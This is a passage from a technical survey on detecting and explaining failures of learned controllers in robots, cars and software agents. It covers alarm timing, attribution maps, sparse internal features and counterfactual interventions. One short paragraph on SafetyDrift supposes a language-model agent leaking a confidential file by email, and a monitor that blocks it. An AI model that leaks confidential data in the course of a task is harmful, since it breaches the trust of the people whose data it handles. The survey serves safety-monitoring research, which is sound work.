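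To test how sensitive their results were to the labels, Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset later, by one second and then by two, and recalculated the scores. VLA-TUG kept its rank on the simulated tasks. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot arm, it had led the version of SAFE with memory by 25.8 to 25.1, but a one-second shift reversed the order.

This test shows what would happen if all the labels were too early by the same amount. It does not cover errors that vary from run to run, or a model that picks the wrong mistake as the onset. In the bowl example, choosing the first miss instead of the tipped bowl would move the onset by four seconds.

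### Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions

A detector can also learn without failed runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FIPER, which raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the controller's choice of action is also uncertain.

FIPER uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar observations.

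FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many plans from the controller at the same moment and calculating their entropy. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose half of the plans pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right. Their variance is 100 cm². Plans spread evenly between those two positions would have a variance of only 33 cm², although many would hit the obstacle. If the range is divided into eight equal parts, the entropy is 1 bit for the two clear choices and 3 bits for the even spread, so entropy correctly ranks the even spread as more uncertain.

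FIPER adds up each measure over a short window of recent steps, then uses successful runs to set a threshold for each measure. Summing over the whole run instead detected failures much later, mainly because failed runs last longer. The table gives average results for five tasks, three simulated and two on real robots. The alarm time is a share of the maximum run length and covers only detected failures.

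| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures are high | Set for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both measures are high | Set separately for each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either measure is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either measure is high | Set separately for each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

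Waiting for both signs delays the alarm but makes it much more reliable. Römer and colleagues prefer the version in the second row, but suggest raising the alarm on either sign when a missed failure could injure someone.

The thresholds were set to allow between 1% and 10% false alarms. For the first row, conformal prediction guarantees this limit on runs like those used for calibration, but the tests also included altered objects and positions. The second row has no such guarantee, because each step brings another chance of a false alarm.

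Römer and colleagues combine accuracy and speed in one score that gives a detected failure more credit the earlier the alarm comes. A detector that raised an alarm in the first step of every run would score 0.5, and FIPER scored 0.65. Like the alarm times in the table, this score does not depend on when the failure began. An alarm at 0.30 may come long before the mistake in one run and after it in another.

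FIPER's two measures can add some information about the onset. If the monitor records when each one crossed its threshold, an engineer can see whether the scene became unfamiliar before the controller became uncertain. But a controller can be wrong without being uncertain. If the braking car's network had trained only at speeds up to 17 m/s, a speed of 20 m/s would be unfamiliar, but the network would still keep the brakes off with little uncertainty. FIPER would give no alarm if it required both measures to cross their thresholds. If either one were enough, it would give an alarm at the start of the run, 2.5 s before a careful driver would brake.

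### The point of no return as a probability

A failure that has begun can sometimes be reversed. Liu and colleagues placed robots in situations that followed a failure and let them continue. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of tasks from the normal starting positions and 20.8% from these situations.

One can look for the point of no return by restarting a run from several of its states. Liu and colleagues did this for one failed run in which GR00T had to stack two bowls. They saved the simulator's state every 20 control steps and restarted the task from each saved state. GR00T succeeded from the two states before the failure and from none of the later ones.

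More restarts from each state would give an estimate of the probability of success there, but many may be necessary. If all ten restarts from a state fail, the true probability of success could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

A true point of no return does not depend on who or what is in control, but even a probability of zero would apply only to that controller. Human operators steering the robot recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 of the failure situations.

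*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies a probability threshold to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as reading files or sending messages. It marks a state as a point of no return if the probability of a safety violation within the next five steps is above 0.85. Which states pass this threshold depends on the type of task, as expected, because an agent that has just read a confidential file is more likely to leak it when its task is writing emails than when it is repairing a program.

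Unlike a true point of no return, the threshold depends on how the agent usually behaves and how far ahead one looks. The braking car, which always crashes from its starting state, shows how much it matters how far ahead one looks. If a step lasts one second, five steps cover 5 s, so the car passes the threshold at 0.5 s, well before its true point of no return at 3.0 s. If a step lasts a quarter of a second, five steps cover only 1.25 s, so the car passes the threshold at 4.25 s, when the crash is already unavoidable.

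The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of recorded runs. If 17 of 20 runs that passed through a state led to a violation, the estimated probability is 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.62 to 0.97.

An agent above the threshold may still be easy to stop. If an agent has read a confidential file and is about to email it to a stranger, a violation may be almost certain without intervention. But a program could still block the email, so the agent doesn't reach the point of no return until it sends the email.

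## Which signals, image regions and past moments drive the warning?

An engineer who knows roughly when a failure began still has a lot of data to search. A robot may record many joint readings 50 times a second, and one camera image contains thousands of pixels. Attribution narrows the search by scoring how much each reading or pixel contributed to the warning.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

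The simplest attribution uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Suppose a monitor for the braking car calculates a danger score from the speed v and the gap d:

F = v²/10 − d.

F is the stopping distance minus the gap. At 3.5 s the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, so F is 10. The gradient of F with respect to speed is v/5 = 4, and with respect to the gap it is −1.

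These two numbers have different units, so one can't compare them directly. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the actual input and a reference input, called the baseline, makes them comparable. If the baseline is a car doing 10 m/s with a gap of 50 m, its score is −40. The contribution of speed is then 4 × 10 = 40, and that of the gap is −1 × −20 = 20. They add up to 60, but the score rose by only 50 from the baseline. The gradient at 20 m/s overstates the effect of speed, because an extra 1 m/s adds less to the stopping distance at lower speeds.

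Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x:

A(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ ∂F/∂x(i) ds, evaluated at b + s(x − b), for s from 0 to 1.

The gradient for speed averages 3 along this line, so speed gets an attribution of 30 and the gap gets 20, which add up to exactly 50. For any smooth function, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(b). In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line.

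The averaging also helps where the output is flat. The braking controller does nothing at any gap above 30 m, so at 35 m every gradient is zero and a plain gradient attribution finds nothing. Now take a baseline of 20 m at the same speed, where the controller brakes at 5 m/s². The line from there to 35 m crosses the threshold, so integrated gradients assign the whole difference of 5 m/s² to the gap. (A neural network would produce a steep slope at the threshold instead of a perfect step, so it has a gradient there.)

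With a baseline of 100 m, however, every attribution is zero, because the controller coasts at both gaps and there is no difference to explain. The choice of baseline therefore determines what the attributions explain. With the 20 m baseline, they explain why the car did not brake as it would have done closer to the wall.

### Scores for past readings

If a monitor uses past readings, one can treat each channel at each time step as a separate input. The attributions then form a table with a row for each channel and a column for each time step.

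Suppose a monitor measures only the gap, every half second, and calculates speed from the last two readings. It predicts the gap one second ahead as three times the latest reading minus twice the previous one, and its danger score is the negative of that prediction. The table compares the braking car at 2.0 s with a car travelling at 10 m/s.

| Reading | Baseline car | Braking car | Contribution to danger score |
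|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at 1.5 s | 65 m | 70 m | +10 |
| Gap at 2.0 s | 60 m | 60 m | 0 |

The predicted gap is 50 m for the baseline car and 40 m for the braking car, and the entire difference is attributed to the reading at 1.5 s, although nothing went wrong then. The larger gap at 1.5 s raises the predicted danger only because it implies a higher speed. A past moment can therefore score high because the monitor used that reading to interpret a later one, not necessarily because the failure began then.

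### RAPT: one score for each channel

Munn and colleagues apply integrated gradients to such a table for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Their monitor, RAPT, uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. The network compresses recent readings into a short code and uses it to estimate every channel's current value. Because it was trained only on normal motion, it tends to estimate abnormal readings poorly.

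For each channel, the network outputs an expected value μ and a variance σ². If the actual reading is o, the channel's score is its negative log-likelihood:

ℓ = ½ log(2πσ²) + (o − μ)²/(2σ²).

The second term measures the deviation relative to the channel's normal variation. If a reading is off by 0.3, this term is 4.5 for a steady channel with σ = 0.1 but 0.5 for a noisier one with σ = 0.3.

RAPT then applies two thresholds. It raises an alarm at time t if

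ℓ(t, i) > M(i) + 5S(i) for any channel i, or the mean of ℓ(t, i) over all channels > M + 3S.

M(i) is the highest score of channel i during a calibration period of normal operation, and S(i) is the standard deviation of its scores. M and S are the corresponding values for the mean. The first threshold detects a large deviation in a single channel, and the second detects smaller deviations spread over many channels.

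The mean channel score alone would hide many faults. In a robot with 100 channels, a fault that raises one channel's score by 20 raises the mean by only 0.2. When Munn and colleagues compared design choices in simulation, using the worst channel's score instead of the mean improved detection by 14.3%, more than any other choice. The channel scores therefore help detect a fault as well as locate it.

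In simulation, RAPT detected 72% of abnormal episodes on average at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, compared with 38% for the best competing method. Munn and colleagues also recorded 78 runs on the real robot, 63 of them with a disturbance such as a push, an extra load or a motor failure. RAPT detected 54 of the 63, while the best competitor detected 18. With an additional check for readings outside their normal range, RAPT detected 56, or 89%. One of the 15 normal runs triggered a false alarm, so the true false-alarm rate on hardware could be as high as about 32%, at the 95% confidence level.

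After an alarm, RAPT applies integrated gradients to the final score. Munn and colleagues say the resulting map highlights where and when the motion first departed from normal, but their main experiments evaluate the alarms and diagnoses, not the map. Because they injected faults of known types in simulation, one could check whether the map points to the affected channel and the time the fault began.

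The diagnoses provide only indirect evidence that the map is right. The language model that interprets the map and the joint records chose among 21 types of failure and was right in 10 of 16 cases. When it also had a camera image from the time of the failure, it was right in 12 (75%), and the correct type was among its top three choices in all 16. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% runs from 48% to 93%. Munn and colleagues had picked failures that develop over time, leaving out those whose type was evident immediately. The results also don't separate the map's contribution from that of the joint records, so a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the map was right.

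### Where a collision detector looks

For images, researchers often use attention heatmaps instead of gradients. Many image networks are transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list using a weighted average of information from all the patches. The weights are called attention, and a heatmap shows which patches received the most attention.

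In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) describe BADAS-2.0, a system from the dashcam company Nexar that predicts collisions from two seconds of video. To make a heatmap, it averages the attention in several of its later layers on a grid of 16 by 16 cells. It gives more weight to recent frames:

w(t) = exp((t − 7)/2) / sum over all t′ of exp((t′ − 7)/2).

If t runs from 0 to 7, the last position gets 40% of the weight and the first gets about 1%. The developers chose these weights in advance, so the heatmap doesn't show when the danger appeared.

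The heatmap test used 1,894 clips in which people had drawn a box around the danger. A heatmap passed if its highest point was inside the box. A random point would pass 11.5% of the time, because the boxes cover that share of the image on average. The false-alarm rates in the table come from a separate set of 1,344 clips.

| Model | Parameters | First trained on driving videos | Highest point inside the box | False alarms |
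|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 300 million | No | 49.8% | 10.9% |
| BADAS-2.0 | 300 million | No | 52.4% | 4.6% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash | 86 million | Yes | 72.1% | 9.7% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite | 22 million | Yes | 69.8% | 12.2% |

The smaller models pointed to the danger more often, which Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute to their earlier training. Before learning to predict collisions, the smaller models had trained on 2.25 million unlabelled driving videos, whereas the large models had trained on general videos. Size is probably not the reason, since the larger of the two models trained on driving videos did slightly better.

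Models with better heatmaps also didn't give better warnings. The large BADAS-2.0 model had the fewest false alarms and detected 91.3% of collisions before they happened, compared with 85.5% for the smallest model. Choosing a detector by its heatmaps would therefore lead to more false alarms and more missed collisions.

If most dangers appear in similar places, such as the road directly ahead, always guessing the most common position might do much better than the random baseline of 11.5%. Comparing the heatmaps with that fixed guess would show how much information they add beyond it.

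The test also measures whether a heatmap agrees with people, not whether it shows what the network used. If a network predicted collisions from a distant car's brake lights, an accurate heatmap would highlight those lights but fail the test whenever the box was around a nearer car. A network can also attend to a pedestrian who has no effect on its prediction, because later layers may ignore that information. Attention therefore only suggests a cause, which needs a further test, such as covering the region to see whether the warning changes. Chakraborty and Bansal did this with the marking that had misled the taxiing aircraft.

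Nexar also trained a language model to describe the danger and recommend an action from the most dangerous frame, with a box drawn where BADAS-2.0 attended. Its recommendation was identical to the human-written one in 43.6% of cases, up from 12.2% before this training. The language model learned from people's descriptions of the scenes, so it may describe the danger correctly even when BADAS-2.0 reacted to something else.

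### Turning a heatmap into an alarm

ThirdEye, an earlier monitor for simulated cars, used attention maps to decide when to raise an alarm. It reduced each map to a single number, for example by averaging its pixels, and treated unusual values as a sign of danger. The version that worked best used the change from one map to the next.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared it with two other approaches. SelfOracle compresses and reconstructs each camera image and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. A deep ensemble consists of several steering networks trained from different random starting points, and it raises an alarm when their steering angles disagree.

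The tests included 265 failures of a lane-keeping car. Some occurred in bad weather or darkness, and others in sunshine because the steering network itself was faulty. The table gives F3 scores, which put more weight on recall than F1 scores do and are shown here out of 100.

| Monitor | Severe weather or darkness | Milder weather | Faulty network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
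| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

ThirdEye detected 88% of the failures on average, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It did much better than SelfOracle when the network was faulty, because the images in those runs looked normal and a monitor that examined only the images had little to detect. Computing a heatmap for every image also made ThirdEye about 105 times slower than the ensembles. The comparison is not quite even, because Grewal and colleagues had to retrain the steering networks for the ensembles.

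These results cover the alarms, not whether ThirdEye's maps pointed to the right place. An ensemble provides no map, since its disagreement is one number for the whole image. But an engineer could use the ensemble to raise the alarm and calculate a map afterwards, when speed matters less. For example, they could apply integrated gradients to the disagreement to find the regions that made the networks differ.

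### Naming what is active inside the controller

Attributions to pixels or joint readings don't show what happens inside the controller. When a gripper closes beside a bowl, the controller may have misjudged the bowl's position, or it may have decided to close too early. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases with a method called MIND.

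A controller's internal activations are hard to interpret because each number mixes many concepts. MIND separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each list of activations x from a few of many possible components, called features:

x̂ = c + sum over i of α(i)u(i).

Here u(i) is the direction of feature i, α(i) is its strength, which is never negative, and c is a constant. Training minimises

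‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum over i of α(i).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. For OpenVLA, the autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time.

A program then names features after concepts from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the concept is true. The name must also meet both thresholds on runs that weren't used to choose it.

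To detect failures, MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over three recent periods and how often it switched on and off. If z(j) are these numbers and w(j) their learned weights, the alarm score s differs from its average s̄ on successful runs by

s − s̄ = sum over j of w(j)(z(j) − z̄(j)),

where z̄(j) is the average of z(j) on successful runs. Each term is the contribution of one number, and adding the terms for all features with the same name gives the contribution of that concept. Integrated gradients with z̄ as the baseline would give the same result, but a weighted sum needs no integration.

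In one OpenVLA run, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had become active. But the largest share, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which does little to explain what went wrong.

Inactive features are also weaker evidence than active ones. Under the naming rule, a feature can be inactive for up to 95% of the moments when its concept is true, although other features may share its name and be active for some of those moments. MIND still reports that the controller did not represent a concept if the features with that name stayed inactive.

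### Do the named features work?

To test whether features affect the robot's movements, Ahmed and colleagues fixed one at 1.5 times its highest normal strength. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Fixing unrelated features had little effect.

In π0.5, the same test moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Holding a feature named for movement in the positive x direction at a fixed value cut the share of steps that moved that way from 36% to 6%. The feature had correctly predicted this movement in normal runs, so a feature can reliably indicate an action even when strengthening it has the opposite effect.

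For detection, they compared the named features with a monitor that used all the activations. The table gives the ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Controller and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot placing a pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
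| π0.5, real robot stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Using only named features therefore did not reduce accuracy much. In the simulated π0.5 tasks, it cut false alarms from 6% to 3%, and the typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. On the real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than guessing. The operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the monitors had little to learn from.

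The explanations were less accurate than the alarms. A language model turned the record of active concepts into a short description and a type of failure. For OpenVLA, the type was right in 15 of 48 failures, and a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. However, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about what had happened agreed with the record, and the most important concept usually stayed among the top three when the researchers refitted the monitor on resampled data. An explanation can therefore be stable and match the monitor's data but still give the wrong type of failure. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the wrong types to the list of concepts, which does not cover the task stages that distinguish one type of failure from another.

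### Does a monitor need to look inside?

Ahmed and colleagues compared two ways of reading the controller's activations but did not test whether a monitor could do as well using the robot's movements and commands. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for two driving networks: LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

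For each network, they trained one monitor on internal activations, one on information available from outside the network, and one on both. The outside information for LaneSegNet was only the predicted lanes. For VAD, it was the planned path, the car's own state and the driving command, such as "turn left". The table again gives the ROC-AUC.

| Failure to be predicted | Internal activations | Outside information | Both |
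|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD: path comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

The second row is partly circular, because the planned path is both an input to the monitor and part of the failure definition. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two rows, where the definition also depends on roads or road users that the outside monitor had no data on. The outside monitor still did better for the edge of the road, and the two monitors were practically equal for other road users. Adding internal activations did not produce a statistically clear improvement in any of their tests.

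A weaker comparison would have led to the opposite conclusion. When Advani and colleagues counted a collision or a deviation of more than 2 m as failure, internal activations scored 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the planned path and driving command and 0.753 for the car's state and driving command. All three together scored 0.900.

They also found that a monitor can score well by making an easy distinction. In one test, monitors predicted whether the final direction of VAD's path would be off by more than 10°. A monitor using internal activations scored 0.910, but the driving command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance. An attribution for such a monitor might correctly show that the turn raised its warning score, but it would do little to explain why VAD failed in one turn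 and not in another.

Both networks worked on recorded drives, so VAD's planned paths never affected what the car did next. The results may differ in a closed loop or for robot arms. They also only measure prediction, so named features may still help explain a failure even if they don't improve the alarm. But an attribution can identify only inputs that the monitor uses. With two equally accurate monitors, the same failure could be attributed to the planned path in one and to an internal feature in the other, and their accuracy wouldn't help in choosing between these explanations.

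### Readings that guarantee the same actions

None of these scores guarantees what the controller will do if the low-scoring inputs change. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) instead look for a provably sufficient set of readings, meaning that if these readings keep their values, the controller will choose the same actions whatever the other readings are. When the braking car coasts 35 m from the wall, the gap alone is sufficient, because the car would coast at that distance at any speed.

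For a run of k steps, let s(t) be the recorded state and a(t) the action at step t, and let N be the controller's network. A set E of readings is an explanation if, for every sequence of states x(1), …, x(k) that the physics allows,

x(t) agrees with s(t) on all readings in E ⇒ N(x(t)) = a(t) for every step t.

The physics links the steps, so fixing an early reading may also determine later ones, which the explanation can then leave out. A program called a verifier checks a proposed set of readings by searching for a permitted sequence that keeps those readings but changes an action. If none exists, the set is an explanation.

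An explanation is minimal if removing any reading would break the guarantee. To find a minimal set, one can start with all the readings and try to remove them one by one. The direct method checks all k steps together, which requires k copies of the network. Bassan and colleagues instead work forwards one step at a time and keep all later readings fixed. The first action that could change is then the one at the current step, so each check needs only one copy.

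A minimal set may still be larger than one built from different readings. To find the smallest set, the method first finds the groups of readings that could alter an action if changed. Every explanation must include at least one reading from each group, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest explanation.

The tests of these methods used GridWorld, in which a simulated agent moves around obstacles on a grid. Each state has eight readings, and the runs had up to 14 steps. The averages cover only the runs that each method solved within the time limit.

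| Goal | Method | Average time | Average readings in explanation | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal set | All steps together | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal set | One step at a time | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest set | All steps together | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Smallest set | From groups that could alter an action | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

In one run of eight steps, five of the 64 readings were enough to guarantee the whole path. Most gave the agent's position at the start, and one was a sensor reading at the sixth step. Bassan and colleagues report that popular attribution methods were faster but often selected readings that did not guarantee the actions. But as with other exact checks of neural networks, the computation time can grow exponentially with the network's size, and a camera image has thousands of inputs instead of eight per step. The paper lists larger systems as future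 work.

The guarantee also covers only the actions, not the violation. Suppose an engineer wants to explain why the braking car coasted at 3.0 s and 3.25 s and braked at 3.5 s. The gap and speed at 3.0 s form a minimal explanation, because together they determine everything that follows. But the gap of 30 m at 3.5 s is sufficient by itself, because a moving car only gets closer to the wall and so the gap must have been above 30 m at the two earlier steps. This is the smallest explanation, and it leaves out the speed. A car moving at 10 m/s could have the same gap at 3.5 s and take the same three actions, but it would stop 20 m from the wall.

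## What would have had to be different to prevent the failure?

To find out what would have prevented a crash, an engineer has to change something, rerun the system and see whether the crash still happens. Researchers call the change an intervention and the altered run a counterfactual. A guarantee about the controller's actions does not show what would have prevented the crash, and the causation monitors of Zhang and colleagues involve no interventions. An engineer can intervene on the controller's actions, on the objects around the system or on how the controller responds to its inputs.

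### How much extra braking would have been enough?

In the braking example, the simplest intervention is to brake briefly while the controller would have coasted, then return control to it. The controller will still brake at a gap of 30 m, and from there the car can stop in time only if its speed is below 17.3 m/s. The car has to lose about 2.7 m/s beforehand, which takes 0.54 s of full braking.

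| Extra braking | Speed at a gap of 30 m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m/s | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 17.5 m/s | Hits the wall at 2.5 m/s |
| 0.54 s | 17.3 m/s | Stops 7 cm from the wall |
| 1 s | 15 m/s | Stops 7.5 m from the wall |

The car could have braked for these 0.54 s at any time, as long as it finished before the gap reached 30 m. The latest possible start is just before 3.0 s, the point of no return. But the controller was doing the same thing at 3.0 s as it had been since the start, so no single moment is the cause of the failure.

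This is a problem for methods that rank time steps by changing one at a time. With half-second steps, such a method would find that no step matters, because braking in any one of them doesn't prevent the crash. With one-second steps, it would find that the first three matter equally, and the choice of a single most important step would depend on how the method breaks ties. Testing several steps together avoids the problem, but a run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

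### Randomising the controller's actions

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, describe a method called StateMask that learns which steps matter without trying every combination. It trains a second network, the mask network, to decide at each step whether the controller acts normally or takes a random action. The aim is to randomise steps without changing the total reward, which is the score the controller was trained to maximise. If π is the controller, π̄ is the partly randomised controller and η is the average total reward over many runs, training minimises

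|η(π) − η(π̄)|.

A step's importance is the probability that the mask network lets the controller act normally. If random actions leave the reward unchanged, the step is unimportant.

RICE uses a simpler version. If random actions are never better on average than the controller's own, randomising can only lower the reward, so keeping the difference small is the same as maximising η(π̄). The mask network could achieve that by never randomising, so it receives a small bonus for every step it randomises. The simpler version reduced training time by 16.8% on average.

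To check the scores, Cheng and colleagues find the stretch of steps with the highest average importance, randomise the actions there and let the controller finish the run. If d is the resulting change in reward, D the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the run, the score is

log(d/D) − log(l/L).

A stretch that covers a tenth of the run and produces half of the largest possible change scores log 5, or 1.6. Both versions scored about the same, and both did better than randomly chosen steps in all eight tasks. One task was to drive a simulated car through traffic. In one run, the car crossed two lanes into another car's lane and hit that car, and the mask network marked the lane change as the important step. That location is plausible, but this is a single example.

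### Important for reward or for safety?

The driving simulator in this test penalises collisions and leaving the road, but it also rewards moving forward and keeping up speed. A step can therefore count as important because a random action there would slow the car. An engineer could avoid this by training the mask network on a reward that depends only on whether the run breaks the safety requirement.

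Even then, the scores may not reveal the controller's mistake. Suppose the braking car's only reward is −1 for a crash. During the first three seconds at 20 m/s, random actions can only help, because coasting makes a crash certain and random actions sometimes brake. The original StateMask counts any change in reward, including an improvement, so it could mark these steps as important. But it compares averages over many runs, so improvements in some runs can cancel losses in others. The version in RICE maximises the reward, so it would learn to randomise these steps and score them as unimportant.

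The simpler version assumes that random actions are never better on average than the controller's. This is reasonable for a well-trained controller in most states, but it can fail in the very states where the controller is making a mistake. The check described above doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures only how much the reward changes, and randomising a good action can change the reward as much as randomising a bad one.

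### Alternative sequences of actions

A random action can show that a step matters, but not what the controller should have done instead. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) goes back k steps from the failure and searches for a sequence of actions from that state that would have avoided it.

The search is for actions because a safe state may have been out of reach. If a car hits the vehicle ahead, it would have been safe in the lane to its left or right. But if another vehicle was blocking the way to the left, the car could only have reached the right lane.

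A good alternative should meet five criteria:

- It avoids the failure if all random influences, such as the behaviour of other cars, stay as they were.
- Its actions are close to the original ones.
- It changes few actions.
- It would probably also work if the random influences were different.
- Its changes come shortly before the failure, because people tend to look for alternatives among recent events.

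ACTER rejects any sequence that still leads to the failure. The other criteria can conflict, since an alternative that changes fewer actions may be less reliable. ACTER therefore uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate sequences. It returns several alternatives, none of which is worse than another on every criterion.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes from a simulated highway. At each step, the car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and ACTER could change the last five actions. They compared ACTER with five methods that pick one action and try random replacements for it. The last column gives the average probability that an alternative would still prevent the crash under different random influences.

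| Actions changed | Crashes with an alternative | Would also work under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One or more, chosen by ACTER | 89% | 85% |
| One, where the controller was least certain | 53% | 75% |
| One, where the controller's estimate of future reward peaked | 44% | 76% |
| One, where the estimated reward depended most on the action | 23% | 66% |
| One, where the reward was at a low point | 20% | 61% |
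| One, where the controller was most certain | 15% | 62% |

Changing one action would therefore have prevented at least 53% of these crashes, but only if the method picked the right action. ACTER changed 1.5 of the five actions on average, so part of its advantage comes from being allowed to change more than one.

In a second task, a simulated farm, ACTER found an alternative for each of the 62 tomato plants that had died. Harvesting earlier was often enough. But for every method, the reported probability that an alternative would also work in different weather was zero. An intervention that would have prevented one failure may therefore be useless as general advice.

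### What happens after the change?

ACTER can find only changes within the last k steps before a failure. The braking car hits the wall at 5.5 s. If a step lasts half a second and k is five, the search begins at 3.0 s, when it is already too late to prevent the crash.

The search might still appear to succeed, because Gajcin and Dusparic define success by the state at the end of the sequence. If the car brakes fully from 3.0 s, at 5.5 s it is still 5.6 m from the wall but moving at 7.5 m/s, and it will touch the wall at 7.0 s. An engineer should therefore continue the simulation until the car has stopped.

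The result also depends on what determines the later actions. Suppose the car brakes for an extra half second, from 2.5 s to 3.0 s. ACTER can leave the later actions at their recorded times, so full braking starts again at 3.5 s and the car stops 1.25 m from the wall. If the controller chooses the later actions instead, as in Cheng and colleagues' check, it waits until the gap is 30 m before braking again, and the car hits the wall at 2.5 m/s. Other actions would therefore have prevented the crash, but this controller would still have crashed after the same extra braking.

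### When actions can vary by any amount

A car can brake gently as well as fully, so a method for continuous actions has to measure how far each action changes. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, add up the relative changes:

distance = sum over all steps t of |a(t) − a′(t)| / (|a(t)| + δ).

Here a(t) is the original action, a′(t) is the alternative and δ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. The method searches for the sequence closest to the original, by this distance, that has a higher total reward. It trains an alternative controller on many recorded runs and, at the end of each run, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance.

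They can also require certain actions in certain states. In one example, a program chooses insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. The original doses earned a reward of 12.8 over an hour. An alternative earned 13.7 while still giving 0.03 units of insulin whenever the patient's blood glucose was below 100 mg/dL.

A higher reward does not guarantee safety. If the reward penalizes impact speed, hitting a wall at 5 m/s may earn more than hitting it at 10 m/s. An explanation of what would have prevented a safety failure therefore has to require a positive safety margin rather than a higher reward.

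The distance and ACTER also favour different moments. If the braking car still brakes fully from 3.5 s, 0.28 s of extra braking at the start would prevent the crash, because the car would travel more slowly from then on and have a larger gap at 3.5 s. Extra braking that started just before 3.0 s would have to last almost half a second. Both answers are correct, but the smallest change is at the start of the run, whereas ACTER's preference for recent changes favours one at about 3.0 s.

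### What counts as a cause?

A common test of whether an event caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test fails when more than one event was sufficient. If two people each drop a lit match in a forest and either match is enough to start a fire, the fire would have happened without the first match and also without the second, so by this test neither match caused it.

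Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition that handles such cases. It uses a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that show how they depend on each other. An intervention sets some variables to new values and recalculates the variables that depend on them. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, give a simplified version of the definition. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if

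- the facts and the outcome both occurred,
- changing these facts and nothing else could have changed the outcome, and
- no smaller part of the set would have been enough.

The actual cause of the fire is the two matches together, because preventing the fire requires removing both.

A fact's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it. Each match has a responsibility of 1/2. A fact that belongs to no actual cause has a responsibility of zero.

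A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of facts that produces the outcome when everything else is absent. Either match is a sufficient explanation by itself. Sufficient explanations therefore identify what would be enough to produce an outcome again. Finding what would have had to change to prevent it requires the actual causes.

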